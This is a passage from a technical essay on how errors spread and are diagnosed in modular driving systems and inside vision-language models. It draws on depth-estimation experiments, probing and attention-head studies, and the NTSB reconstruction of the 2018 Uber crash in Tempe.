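Another problem is that when two modules feed a third, improving one of them can make the system worse. Suppose a fusion module reports a pedestrian if either the camera or the lidar detects her. Out of 100 pedestrians, the lidar misses 10 and the camera misses a different 10, so the system misses nobody. A new camera detector halves the camera's misses to five, but the lidar misses those five too, so the system now misses five pedestrians. Retraining the fusion module can't recover them if neither detector's output contains any trace of them.

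Current vision-language models show a milder version of this. Ding (2026), in *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, retrained one such model with each of the 31 possible combinations of five image encoders. Combining the two encoders that did best alone was not the best choice. A strong encoder paired with one that complemented it did as well as all five.

### Better depth, worse detection

Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system that detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. A depth model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the left and right images. A fixed formula turns the disparities into a cloud of 3D points, like a lidar scan, and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in it. The street scenes came from KITTI, a standard driving dataset.

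They trained one version of the depth model to minimise depth error and another to minimise disparity error. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They then trained two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each version's output. The scores are average precision for 3D boxes, out of 100.

| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | Perfect depth |
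|---|---|---|---|
| cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The car detectors got worse because the new depth model is better nearby and worse far away. Depth is $Z = C/d$, where $d$ is the disparity and $C$ depends on the cameras, so a small disparity error $\Delta d$ causes a depth error of about

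$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{C}\,\Delta d$$

The same disparity error causes 16 times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth therefore gives more weight to distant points than training on disparity does. The new model reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but increased it from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. The overall average still improved because most of the measured points are nearby; the figures imply that roughly four-fifths are within 20 metres. Most of the cars, however, are further away. This disparity error counts as upstream error in the three-part split.

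The drop for cars is only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. The drop appears with both detector designs, but all the results depend on a single pair of depth models. It's fair to object that the new model was never better for finding cars, and that the team measured it by the wrong score. But a learned module has no specification beyond its score, and the people who choose the score may not know what every later module needs.

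This objection doesn't explain the pedestrian result. Wu and colleagues scored the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres, where the new depth model is more accurate, and Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. They think the cause was the training data, which included distant pedestrians. The new depth model made those people's point clouds noisier, so the detector learned a less accurate representation of pedestrians and did worse on nearby ones.

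To check, they trained the pedestrian detectors only on people within 20 metres. The better depth model now helped, raising Point-RCNN from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet from 44.10 to 46.14. So the new depth model contained useful information, and the harm came from the later module's approximation or estimation error. But 34.20 is slightly below the 34.42 that Point-RCNN reached with the old depth model and all the training data, so changing both modules did not improve on the original Point-RCNN system.

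Perfect depth improved every detector a lot, including a 28-point gain for cars with Point-RCNN, so large improvements to an early module can help the whole system. But a substitution test doesn't show whether a partial improvement will help. One on this system would correctly identify the depth model as worth improving, yet the team's improvement to it lowered the score.

### Newer vision models

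Ajadalu (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues*, comes close to repeating the experiment. Ajadalu built point clouds from a single camera, again on KITTI, and trained a new Point-RCNN for each of two depth models. The models placed nearly the same share of cars within 1.5 metres of their true distance (60.6% and 59.8% of cars up to 20 metres away, and 33.3% and 33.4% up to 80 metres), but car detection scored 10.50 with one and 9.79 with the other. The depth measure ignores things that matter for fitting a tight box, such as sharp edges. Neither depth model was clearly better to begin with, and the detection gap is small, so this isn't a self-defeating improvement.

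Ajadalu also tried adding information to the interface. Each point had a spare slot, and filling it with another network's confidence that the point belonged to a car cut the detection score to 5.73, compared with 9.83 when the slot was filled with zeros. The boxes were still in roughly the right place seen from above, but apparently had the wrong height or vertical position.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how adapting a detector to a new car affects driving. They adapted three camera-based detectors and passed each one's output, before and after adaptation, to two existing planners in a simulation built from recorded streets. A drive succeeded if the car didn't stall, leave the road, break a traffic rule or cause a collision.

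| Detector | Detection score | Success with PDM-Closed | Success with Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | 0.029 → 0.450 | 71.4% → 79.9% | 48.0% → 60.7% |
| Sparse4D | 0.346 → 0.446 | 79.9% → 80.5% | 56.1% → 58.0% |
| detector from Autoware's software | 0.204 → 0.405 | 76.3% → 82.4% | 59.4% → 58.9% |
| true objects | not applicable | 89.7% | 56.8% |

Five of the six combinations improved and the sixth fell by half a point, so better detection usually improved driving. But the detection score was a poor guide for choosing a detector. After the changes, the lowest-scoring detector gave PDM-Closed its best result. Diffusion Planner did better with four of the six sets of imperfect detections than with the true objects, so a substitution test with this planner could wrongly rule out perception as the source of an error. Alzahrani encountered the same risk with a weak later module.

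In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report robot experiments that are closer to a self-defeating improvement. They took seven versions of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL with extra training in skills that a robot should need, such as pointing to a location or judging distances. Scores on tests of these skills rose by about 15% for spatial understanding, 20% for pointing and 60% for questions about robot actions. They then trained every version to control a simulated robot. None did better than the original model, and most did slightly worse, even though all of the model's parts were retrained. The comparison with a car's depth model is loose, because the vision-language model here is a starting point for training, not a separate module with a readable interface.

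Whether replacing a module improves the system can depend on how much retraining accompanies the change. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced a model's image encoder with one that recognises objects better. The model's score on general question answering rose by 1.2 points when the connector, the small network that passes the encoder's output to the language model, first had its own training, but fell by 2.5 points without it.

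An apparent loss can also come from how researchers measure performance. *Divide and Merge* (2025) notes that the larger version of UniAD detects and tracks road users better than the smaller one but does worse on a common measure of path prediction. That measure covers only the road users that the system detected. A better detector finds more of the distant and half-hidden ones, whose paths are harder to predict, so the average can get worse even if no single prediction does.

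### Making interfaces stricter

Wu and colleagues suggest giving learned modules something closer to a specification, for example by calibrating their outputs. A calibrated detector is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In Chattanooga, the fusion module takes an object's class from whichever detector is more confident, so if a new detector's confidence were inflated, the module would sometimes use its class when the other detector's was more likely to be right. Calibration would prevent that, but it would not have helped with the depth models, whose errors moved from one distance to another.

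Zhu and colleagues show that an interface can hide many unwritten assumptions. Their detector, Sparse4D, was trained on two images a second, but their car supplied ten. The detector calculates speed by dividing the change in position by the time between images, so a 4 cm error produces an apparent speed of 0.08 metres per second over half a second, but 0.4 over a tenth. Although the images were in the right format and the detector was unchanged, parked vehicles appeared to move at a median speed of 0.41 metres per second.

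They fixed this by having the detector update its memory only every half second. StreamPETR needed the same kind of correction and adjustments for the height and lenses of the new cameras. On a car with five cameras, these changes raised its score from 0.041 to 0.420 without retraining. This is strong evidence for repairing the interface first, at least when engineers know how the old and new sensors differ.

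### Updates that keep old answers right

Another approach is to constrain the new module to avoid negative flips, which are mistakes the old module didn't make. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) studied these in image classifiers that have to learn new classes. They add a constant to the network's scores for the new classes only during training, which forces it to find stronger evidence for the old ones. The network also learns to copy the correct answers of the old classifier and of another model trained normally on all the classes.

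On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ordinary update got 9.15% of the old-class test images wrong that the old model had got right. The new method reduced this to 6.09%, with almost the same overall error (32.76% instead of 32.88%). Backward-compatible training, an older method that keeps a new model's internal features comparable with the old one's, reduced it only to 8.99%.

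So the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly, but about one image in 16 still flips. Ricci and colleagues tested the classifier alone, with no later module using its output. The method also preserves only the old model's correct answers. The tracker that adds half a metre depends on the detector being wrong, so it would still break if a new detector kept all the old correct answers and fixed the errors.

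### Testing the whole system again

Engineers can also rerun the whole system after every change and look for anything that got worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring results separately for different slices of the data. In the depth experiment, splitting the disparity error by distance would have revealed the problem before anyone retrained a detector.

A test of a repair has to let the system act. Zhu and colleagues trained a planner to score higher on its complete planned paths, and the score rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But when the planner drove in simulation, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The planner tended to start each path about 0.7 metres per second faster than the car was going. This barely affects the score, but the car follows only the first half second of each path before planning again, so it keeps speeding up. The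 fall in success amounts to only about four of the 90 test situations and could be due to chance, but the measured speed error makes that less likely. Training that took repeated replanning into account raised the success rate to 95.2%.

Full tests are expensive, so Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, tried a cheaper method. They studied small programs that decide where a vision-language model zooms in on a screenshot before it clicks, and twice moved them from a smaller Claude model to a larger one. Instead of rerunning each program, they could show the new model the zoomed images the old one had chosen. Using these replays to decide which programs to keep worked at least as well as spending a fixed extra budget on fresh runs of each program. No program detectably switched from helping to hurting, or the reverse, after either change.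 This is encouraging for model swaps, but it means the study couldn't show whether replay would catch a harmful one. Replay went wrong mainly where none of the old model's zoomed images contained the target.

For robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) proposes rejecting any new component whose interface doesn't match. A component that behaves differently from the old one would be restricted to a sandbox, or would run alongside the old one without controlling the robot. This limits the damage from a bad upgrade, but engineers still have to find out why it was bad.

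### Retraining everything together

Joint retraining deals with entanglement most directly. In the *VLM4VLA* experiments, a robot built on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model completed an average of 3.86 tasks out of five when the team retrained everything, and 2.86 when they retrained everything except the vision encoder. With another model, Paligemma, the same change lowered the average from 3.51 to 0.50.

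Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise with a newer model, Qwen3-VL. They first trained the vision encoder to help predict robot actions, then froze it while training the robot controller. The success rate on a different set of tasks rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. Retraining everything without that first step achieved 56.3%.

Many teams can't retrain a whole system. A supplier may own one of the modules, as with the lidar detector in Chattanooga, or one module may need updates every few hours while another takes weeks to train. Wu and colleagues add that later modules can have different requirements. In their system, the car detector needs accurate depth far away and the pedestrian detector needs it nearby, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

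Joint retraining also removes some of the benefit of having modules. A team that wants to fix the pedestrian detector has to retrain the tracker and planner too, then retest all three because their earlier test results may no longer apply. Unless the team keeps training and scoring the detector on labelled pedestrians, its output may also stop matching its name, as happened with the "find" modules that learned only from final answers.

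## Can errors be located inside a single vision-language model?

If people can trace errors inside a single network as well as between modules, modules lose their main advantage. Vision-language models are a good test because researchers have studied their errors closely and because they have separate parts, though nobody can read what passes between them.

### Three parts without a readable interface

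Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, describe the three parts that most open models have:

1. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into an array of numbers.
2. A connector, usually a small network, converts those arrays into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. A language model processes the converted patches together with the user's question and writes an answer.

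*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a common design in which engineers connect a pretrained language model to an image encoder and train the combination, usually on questions about pictures. This is a weak form of modularity, because engineers can swap or retrain each part. But if the model calls a brown dog black, nobody can check the encoder's output by eye or write out a corrected version for a substitution test, because the output consists of hundreds of arrays with no entry for "dog" or "brown".

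The parts don't have fixed functions either. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced how much context the visual features carried and found that the language model could largely make up for the loss. So the language model can also perform a step that the encoder normally performs.

Asking the model to explain its answer isn't a reliable way to locate errors either. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites studies in which models left out image cues that had influenced their answers, described images that weren't there, or claimed to have looked at an image again when they hadn't.

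### Comparing the encoder with the answer

Fu and colleagues compared what they could get directly from the encoder with what the whole model answered. In one task, the first image has a dot on it and the second has four, and the model has to say which of the four marks the matching point. To test the encoder alone, they compared its arrays at the dots and picked the most similar one. They used models whose encoders had stayed unchanged during training, so the encoder was identical in both tests. They also asked the same questions with a blank image. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2:

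| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| match points in the same scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| find the nearer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

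On the three matching tasks and the odd-one-out task, the whole model did no better, or hardly better, than it did without the picture.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the part responsible. The information mostly survived the connector and the layers of the language model, so it wasn't getting lost on the way. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only slightly. Finally, they retrained each part separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of values each time, and on most tasks retraining the language model helped most. They concluded that the language model makes poor use of the visual information it receives. (Some connectors do lose information. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) cites a test of two designs, neither of which preserved fine spatial detail.)

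One objection is that the encoder test was easier. Fu and colleagues supplied the positions of the dots and the rule for comparing them, while the model had to work these out from the picture and the question. For the depth task, they also trained an extra network on the encoder's features.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) answers part of this objection. It tested 16 models on pictures of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, asking how many blocks there were of each colour. People got every count right for 93.3% of objects and the best model for 7.2%, though there are now stronger models than those tested. Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of objects, while a probe trained on the features entering its language model did so for 65.0%. Training only the language model on 800 examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's score to 68.6%, so the language model could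 learn to use information the encoder was already providing.

The training didn't carry over well to a related question. When asked which colours were most common, the retrained model was right 35.0% of the time from the pictures alone, but 74.2% when it also received its own colour counts as text. For objects where those counts were correct, the figures were 40.8% and 99.4%. This is close to a substitution test, because text is an interface people can read and write. It shows that the model could compare counts it was given, but often didn't work them out from the picture unless the question asked for them.

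Other studies have found similar gaps. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) recovered the slant of textured surfaces accurately from one model's encoder, although the model judged slant poorly. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) placed its probe at the last point before the answer, and the probe still did better than the model's answers in all three models tested. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found information that went unused in several tasks, including matching art styles.

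However, a good encoder score doesn't reliably lead to a good complete model. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of Fu and colleagues' six tasks but never produced the best complete model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) also found that some encoders did better on probes but worse inside a complete model. Engineers who choose a car's detector by its detection score face the same problem.

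### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) demonstrates the difference with a simple task. The model sees a marked squiggle in one image and has to find its exact copy among four squiggles in a second image.

Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time. A readout given the squiggles' positions was right 100% of the time, but it was already nearly perfect at the encoder's output because the two squiggles have identical pixels. Its score therefore reflected the images rather than the language model's processing. A probe restricted to the position where the model produces its answer was right 64% of the time. This fairer comparison reduces the gap from 59 points to 23.

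Zhang then removed the signal this probe was reading, and in another test amplified it. Neither change moved the model's accuracy by more than 0.2 points. So the network had compared the squiggles, but the result the probe found didn't determine the answer.

The model failed differently when it had to match parts of different objects, such as the legs of two animals. The image patches contained useful information, but the probe at the answer position did no better than the model itself, so the information was lost before it reached that position. The language model is the bottleneck in both cases, but an engineer would need a more specific diagnosis to know what to change.

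The choice of probe can also change the diagnosis. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that vision-language models do worse on shapes without names because they rely on verbal labels, even when their internal activity contains enough information about both named and unnamed shapes. With the stricter probe, Zhang found that the gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's answers was nearly the same for squiggles as for shapes with names.

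### Finding and retraining the responsible components

Zhaoning Zhang also found that the two images are compared by a small set of attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 of these comparison heads. When Zhang scrambled which parts of the first image they drew on, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points on squiggles and 32 on matching points in the same scene. Scrambling other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it changes the network and measures the effect on the answer, as a substitution test does with modules.

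Zhang then retrained only those heads on matching parts of different objects, and compared this with retraining other parts of the network:

| Retrained | Qwen3-VL-8B, object parts | InternVL3.5-8B, object parts | InternVL3.5-8B, squiggles |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 43.0% | 35.4% | 52.6% |
| the heads Zhang identified | 71.2% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 58.4% | 47.4% |
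| every layer, slightly | 79.2% | 72.8% | 49.2% |

Retraining the right heads helped a lot, but only two to four points more than retraining random ones. Adjusting every layer slightly, with about the same number of trainable values, worked even better and required no diagnosis. By contrast, diagnosing the eye-scan system that failed on a new scanner showed the team which module needed new labelled data.

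The targeted repair also made InternVL3.5-8B 16 points worse at matching squiggles, because the same heads are used for both tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, however, got better at matching squiggles. Entanglement can therefore occur inside a single network too, and engineers have no list of which other tasks depend on a given head.

### Estimating how many errors come from unused evidence

The studies so far compare average scores. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to classify individual errors. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model was wrong, they checked whether its internal activity contained evidence for the right answer.

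Veikherman and colleagues use a probe that translates image patches into words. A language model's last step turns its internal activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and they applied that step to the patches showing the object. Ranking "yellow" above "red", "blue" and the other colours counts as evidence for yellow. A small classifier combines the rankings from all layers, another probe checks for evidence of the object itself, and both results have to be positive.

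By this measure, the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since the probe itself makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated a lower bound by adding noise to the object, which hides the evidence:

$$\text{share with unused evidence} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe negative} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe negative after noise} \mid \text{error})}$$

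For LLaVA, the probe was negative for 15.6% of errors. The published bound of 77.5% implies that it was negative for about 69% after the noise, since $1 - 0.156/0.69 \approx 0.775$. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

The bound assumes that the probe is negative at least as often when evidence is truly missing as it is after the noise is added. This assumption cannot be checked directly, and it could fail if the probe relies partly on other cues. For example, the probe might indicate evidence of yellow because the object is a banana. Noise on the banana would hide both the colour and that cue, so the probe would make fewer such mistakes on noisy pictures than on ordinary ones, and the bound would be too high.

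Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether the diagnosis predicts which errors a remedy can fix. For every error, they increased the model's attention to the part of the image containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. Both groups received the same treatment, so the difference supports the diagnosis. But about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly unused evidence remained, and the method needs someone to mark the object first. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also raised accuracy in several families of models by highlighting relevant regions, without retraining.

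Genpei Zhang's *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) offers a test that needs less access. The test blurs the part of the image that the question is about and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change. Zhang tested six models on 83 examples where one model's output had hardly changed. Probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred images from clean ones 72–79% of the time, but the top answer changed in only 2–11% of cases.

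Zhang subtracts the second number from the first to get a gap of about 0.7. This overstates the problem, because guessing would already score 50% on the probe's task and Zhang chose the examples because one of the models had barely reacted to the blur. An answer that stays the same may also be correct. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B made errors on 15% of the fifth of examples where it reacted least, compared with 25% of the fifth where it reacted most.

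### A tree of questions

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, come closest to a module-by-module diagnosis of a single model. They study questions that need both recognition and knowledge, such as what year the actor in a photograph was born. For each question, they run a series of tests on the model:

1. Ask whether the picture shows the correct person, place or species, and ask again with three wrong names. If the model doesn't answer yes to the correct name and no to all the others, the label is "unknown entity".
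2. If the model passes, ask the original question. If the answer is right, the label is "success".
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the name included, as in "What year was Tom Cruise born?" If the model now gets it right, the label is "unrecallable fact". If it is still wrong, the label is "unknown fact".

A fifth label, "visual-evidence failure", covers deliberately damaged pictures. Vo and colleagues took pictures the model had recognised and added more and more blur, noise and compression until it no longer recognised them.

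The third step is a substitution test, which gives the model the correct recognition result in words and checks whether its answer improves. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, argues that some models fail on image questions because they must first identify the person in the picture and then recall the fact, whereas a text question provides the name from the start.

Vo and colleagues tested four models on 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. They had removed every question that any of the models could answer with a blank image. "Unknown fact" was usually the most common label, at 37–38% of the first set and 51–64% of the second. "Unrecallable fact" accounted for 13–21%. In these cases the model recognised the subject and could produce the fact, but didn't connect the two.

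### Predicting the type of error

These tests require someone to know the right name and the right answer. To avoid that requirement, Vo and colleagues trained probes to predict the labels from the model's internal activity before it starts to answer. The scores below, averaged over the four models, combine the share of a class's cases that a probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

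| What the probe had to distinguish | Best probe | Published chance level |
|---|---|---|
| recognised or unrecognised | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| damaged picture or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| right or wrong answer, once recognised | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 for damaged pictures is less impressive than it looks, because one class contained only artificially damaged pictures and the other only undamaged originals, so a probe could do well just by detecting blur. Vo and colleagues warn that the result doesn't cover natural problems such as a half-hidden object or an unusual viewpoint. When they trained the probe on the first set of questions and tested it on the plants and animals, the score fell to 84.9.

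Two of the chance levels also look wrong. On this measure, chance is roughly the share of cases in the class the probe is meant to detect. Vo and colleagues made the "damaged" and "unknown entity" classes the same size, so chance should be about 50, not 31.4. Unrecallable facts make up around 30% of the fact errors, so chance there should be about 30, not 49.8. One of the weaker probes scored 33.2 on facts, which would be close to the worst possible score if chance were 49.8. The two figures may have been swapped. If so, the probe for facts is better than the paper suggests, though a score of 53.5 would still mean many mistakes.

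Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a remedy for each question. For a damaged picture, GPT-5 produced a clearer version. For an unknown entity, it identified and described the subject. For an unrecallable fact, it added the vision-language model's own guess at the subject's name to the question, and for an unknown fact, it supplied relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. On plants and animals, for example, Gemma-3-12B improved from 10.1% to 46.6%.

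Most of that gain could come from GPT-5's knowledge rather than from the diagnosis. In most settings, the largest part of the gain came from questions labelled "unknown fact", where GPT-5 supplied outside information. Vo and colleagues compare accuracy only before and after the help, so they can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the added knowledge. To do that, they would need to give some questions a randomly chosen remedy, or give every question both the name and the facts. If supplying everything each time worked just as well, the diagnosis would at most save effort. The remedy for unrecallable facts tests the diagnosis more fairly, since it adds no new facts.

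Vo and colleagues say their labels describe how a model behaves in these tests and are not "causal ground truth". For example, a model might recognise a moth well enough to pass the first step but not precisely enough to recall where it lives. The third step would then produce the label "unrecallable fact", although the problem began with recognition.

### Putting names to a network's features

Probes test only for properties that someone chose in advance. Another approach is to extract features from the network with a sparse autoencoder, as Luthra did with a language model, and then work out what each feature responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this for six image networks.

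Participants studied nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and a synthetic picture made to activate it. Some then clicked on the place in a new picture where they expected the feature to respond. Others described the feature. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. In the clicking test, chance performance scores 50, and a click on the spot where the feature responds most strongly scores 100.

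| Network | Clicking score | Confidence in descriptions (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled pictures | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

People did much better than chance on every network. But they did worse on CLIP and SigLIP, the encoders that vision-language models most often use, than on the older ViT-B, which is the same size. People's descriptions also fitted the pictures less well for the newer networks. Better performance on visual tasks didn't explain the difference. Features that respond to one compact area were easier to understand than features that respond all over the picture.

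People were most confident about DINOv2 even though it had the lowest clicking score, so an investigator could easily give a feature a convincing but wrong name. Earlier tests, in which participants chose which of two pictures would activate a unit, overstated people's ability. Colin and colleagues found that for one network, participants were right 60% of the time even when the example pictures were almost uninformative. They could often rule out one option by guessing what the unit did not respond to.

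Even a correct name describes only what a feature responds to, not whether it caused a particular error. To test that, an investigator would have to change the feature and rerun the network, as Zhaoning Zhang did with attention heads.

### Cost, access and evidence compared with modules

People can locate some errors inside a single network, but the methods differ in what they require and what they can establish:

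| Method | What the investigator needs | What a clear result shows |
|---|---|---|
| correct a module's output | a readable interface and the correct output | that module's error affected the outcome |
| put the missing information in the question | the correct information and a way to question the model | the model can answer once it has that information |
| train a probe | the model's internal activity and labelled examples | the information is present |
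| change internal activity | control over the model's internal activity and comparison runs | the changed component affects the answer |

Computing costs are not the main obstacle. Zhaoning Zhang's whole study took about 90 hours of computing, mostly on one graphics card. Correcting and rating the output of the captioning system's three modules cost $1,850, mostly for human work, and Colin and colleagues paid their participants about $1,300 in total.

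The bigger drawback of probes is that somebody has to decide what to look for. A pedestrian detector lists every pedestrian it finds, whether or not anyone plans to investigate. A probe for colours cannot find a missed wheelchair user, so an investigator would need a new probe and new labelled examples. Veikherman and colleagues reduced this work with a probe that can learn a new colour from a few dozen examples, but they tested only colours, materials and shapes.

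Access to a model's internals is a harder problem. The studies that read or changed internal activity all used models whose internal values are public. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* also tested four commercial models, but only by sending them questions. Vo and colleagues' tree of questions could work on such models, and so could Genpei Zhang's blur test if the company reveals output probabilities. The probes could not. A modular system has a similar problem when its interfaces are unreadable, as in UniAD, or when a supplier keeps a module closed.

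The evidence from a single network is also weaker for any particular failure. Diagnostic graphs come with a guarantee about how many faults they can identify, if their assumptions hold. The nearest equivalent for a single network is Veikherman and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns the share of errors in a large set rather than any one error.

Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian. If its perception system has separate modules, or is an agent that calls a separate detector, an investigator who knows the pedestrian was there can run a substitution test. With a single network, a probe might indicate that the encoder's output probably contained a pedestrian. To show that the language model failed to use this information, the investigator would have to alter the network's internal activity, rerun it on the same images and see whether the answer changed. In Veikherman and colleagues'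 experiment, such a change corrected only about a quarter of the errors for which the probe had found evidence.

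## Do investigators, regulators and users gain from modules?

Most people who need to examine a failure did not build the system, so they depend on whatever the company recorded and is willing to hand over. The best-documented example is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the seconds before the crash from the system's data.

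### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's system was modular. Its perception stage combined lidar, radar and cameras to detect and track objects, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". A prediction stage then estimated where the object would go from its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. For example, the system usually gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the system could predict from her speed that she would cross, provided it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

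If an object's class changed, the prediction stage ignored its earlier positions and started again, as if the object had only just appeared. The log shows what this did to the woman with the bicycle:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, like all later classes) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
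| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and directly in its way |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When it kept one class long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

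At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had designed the system to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, in case of a false alarm or the human operator taking over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it still could not avoid her within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

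### Which module was at fault?

Correcting either the classifier or the prediction stage would probably have been enough. If the classifier had classified her as a pedestrian throughout, the prediction stage could have worked out from her speed that she was crossing. Even with the wrong class, the prediction stage could have used her sideways movement if it had kept her earlier positions. A step-by-step substitution test would have stopped at the classifier, because correcting it fixes the outcome, and missed the rule that discarded her earlier positions.

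The two faults caused most of their harm together, because each time the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "other", the rule discarded the record of where the object had been. Scoring either stage separately could easily have missed the problem.

An assertion on the interface that flags objects whose class keeps changing, like Kang and colleagues' flicker check, might have caught it. By 2.7 seconds before impact, the class had changed several times. The logged speeds put the car about 50 metres away then, far enough to stop even within Uber's braking limits. But classes probably also change for many harmless objects, and Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms.

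The log also allows a rough estimate of how much that delay mattered. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 22} \approx 8.5 \text{ m/s}^2$$

which is above the system's limit of 7. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. If the system had started braking at once and as hard as both limits allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 31 to 35 mph. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 22 mph. The delay therefore made the crash worse, but preventing it within those limits required a better prediction earlier on.

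Uber tested its repairs by running the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. Uber reported that the new version classified the pedestrian correctly from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed and could predict that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It also contained other changes, so the replay doesn't show which of them made the difference.

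### What investigators gained from the logs

Without the logs, investigators could have reached a very different conclusion. On the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, so it looks as if she stepped out of the dark too late for anyone to react. The radar log shows that the system had detected her more than three seconds earlier than that. (NTSB investigators also visited the road at night and found that people could see much better there than the video suggests.)

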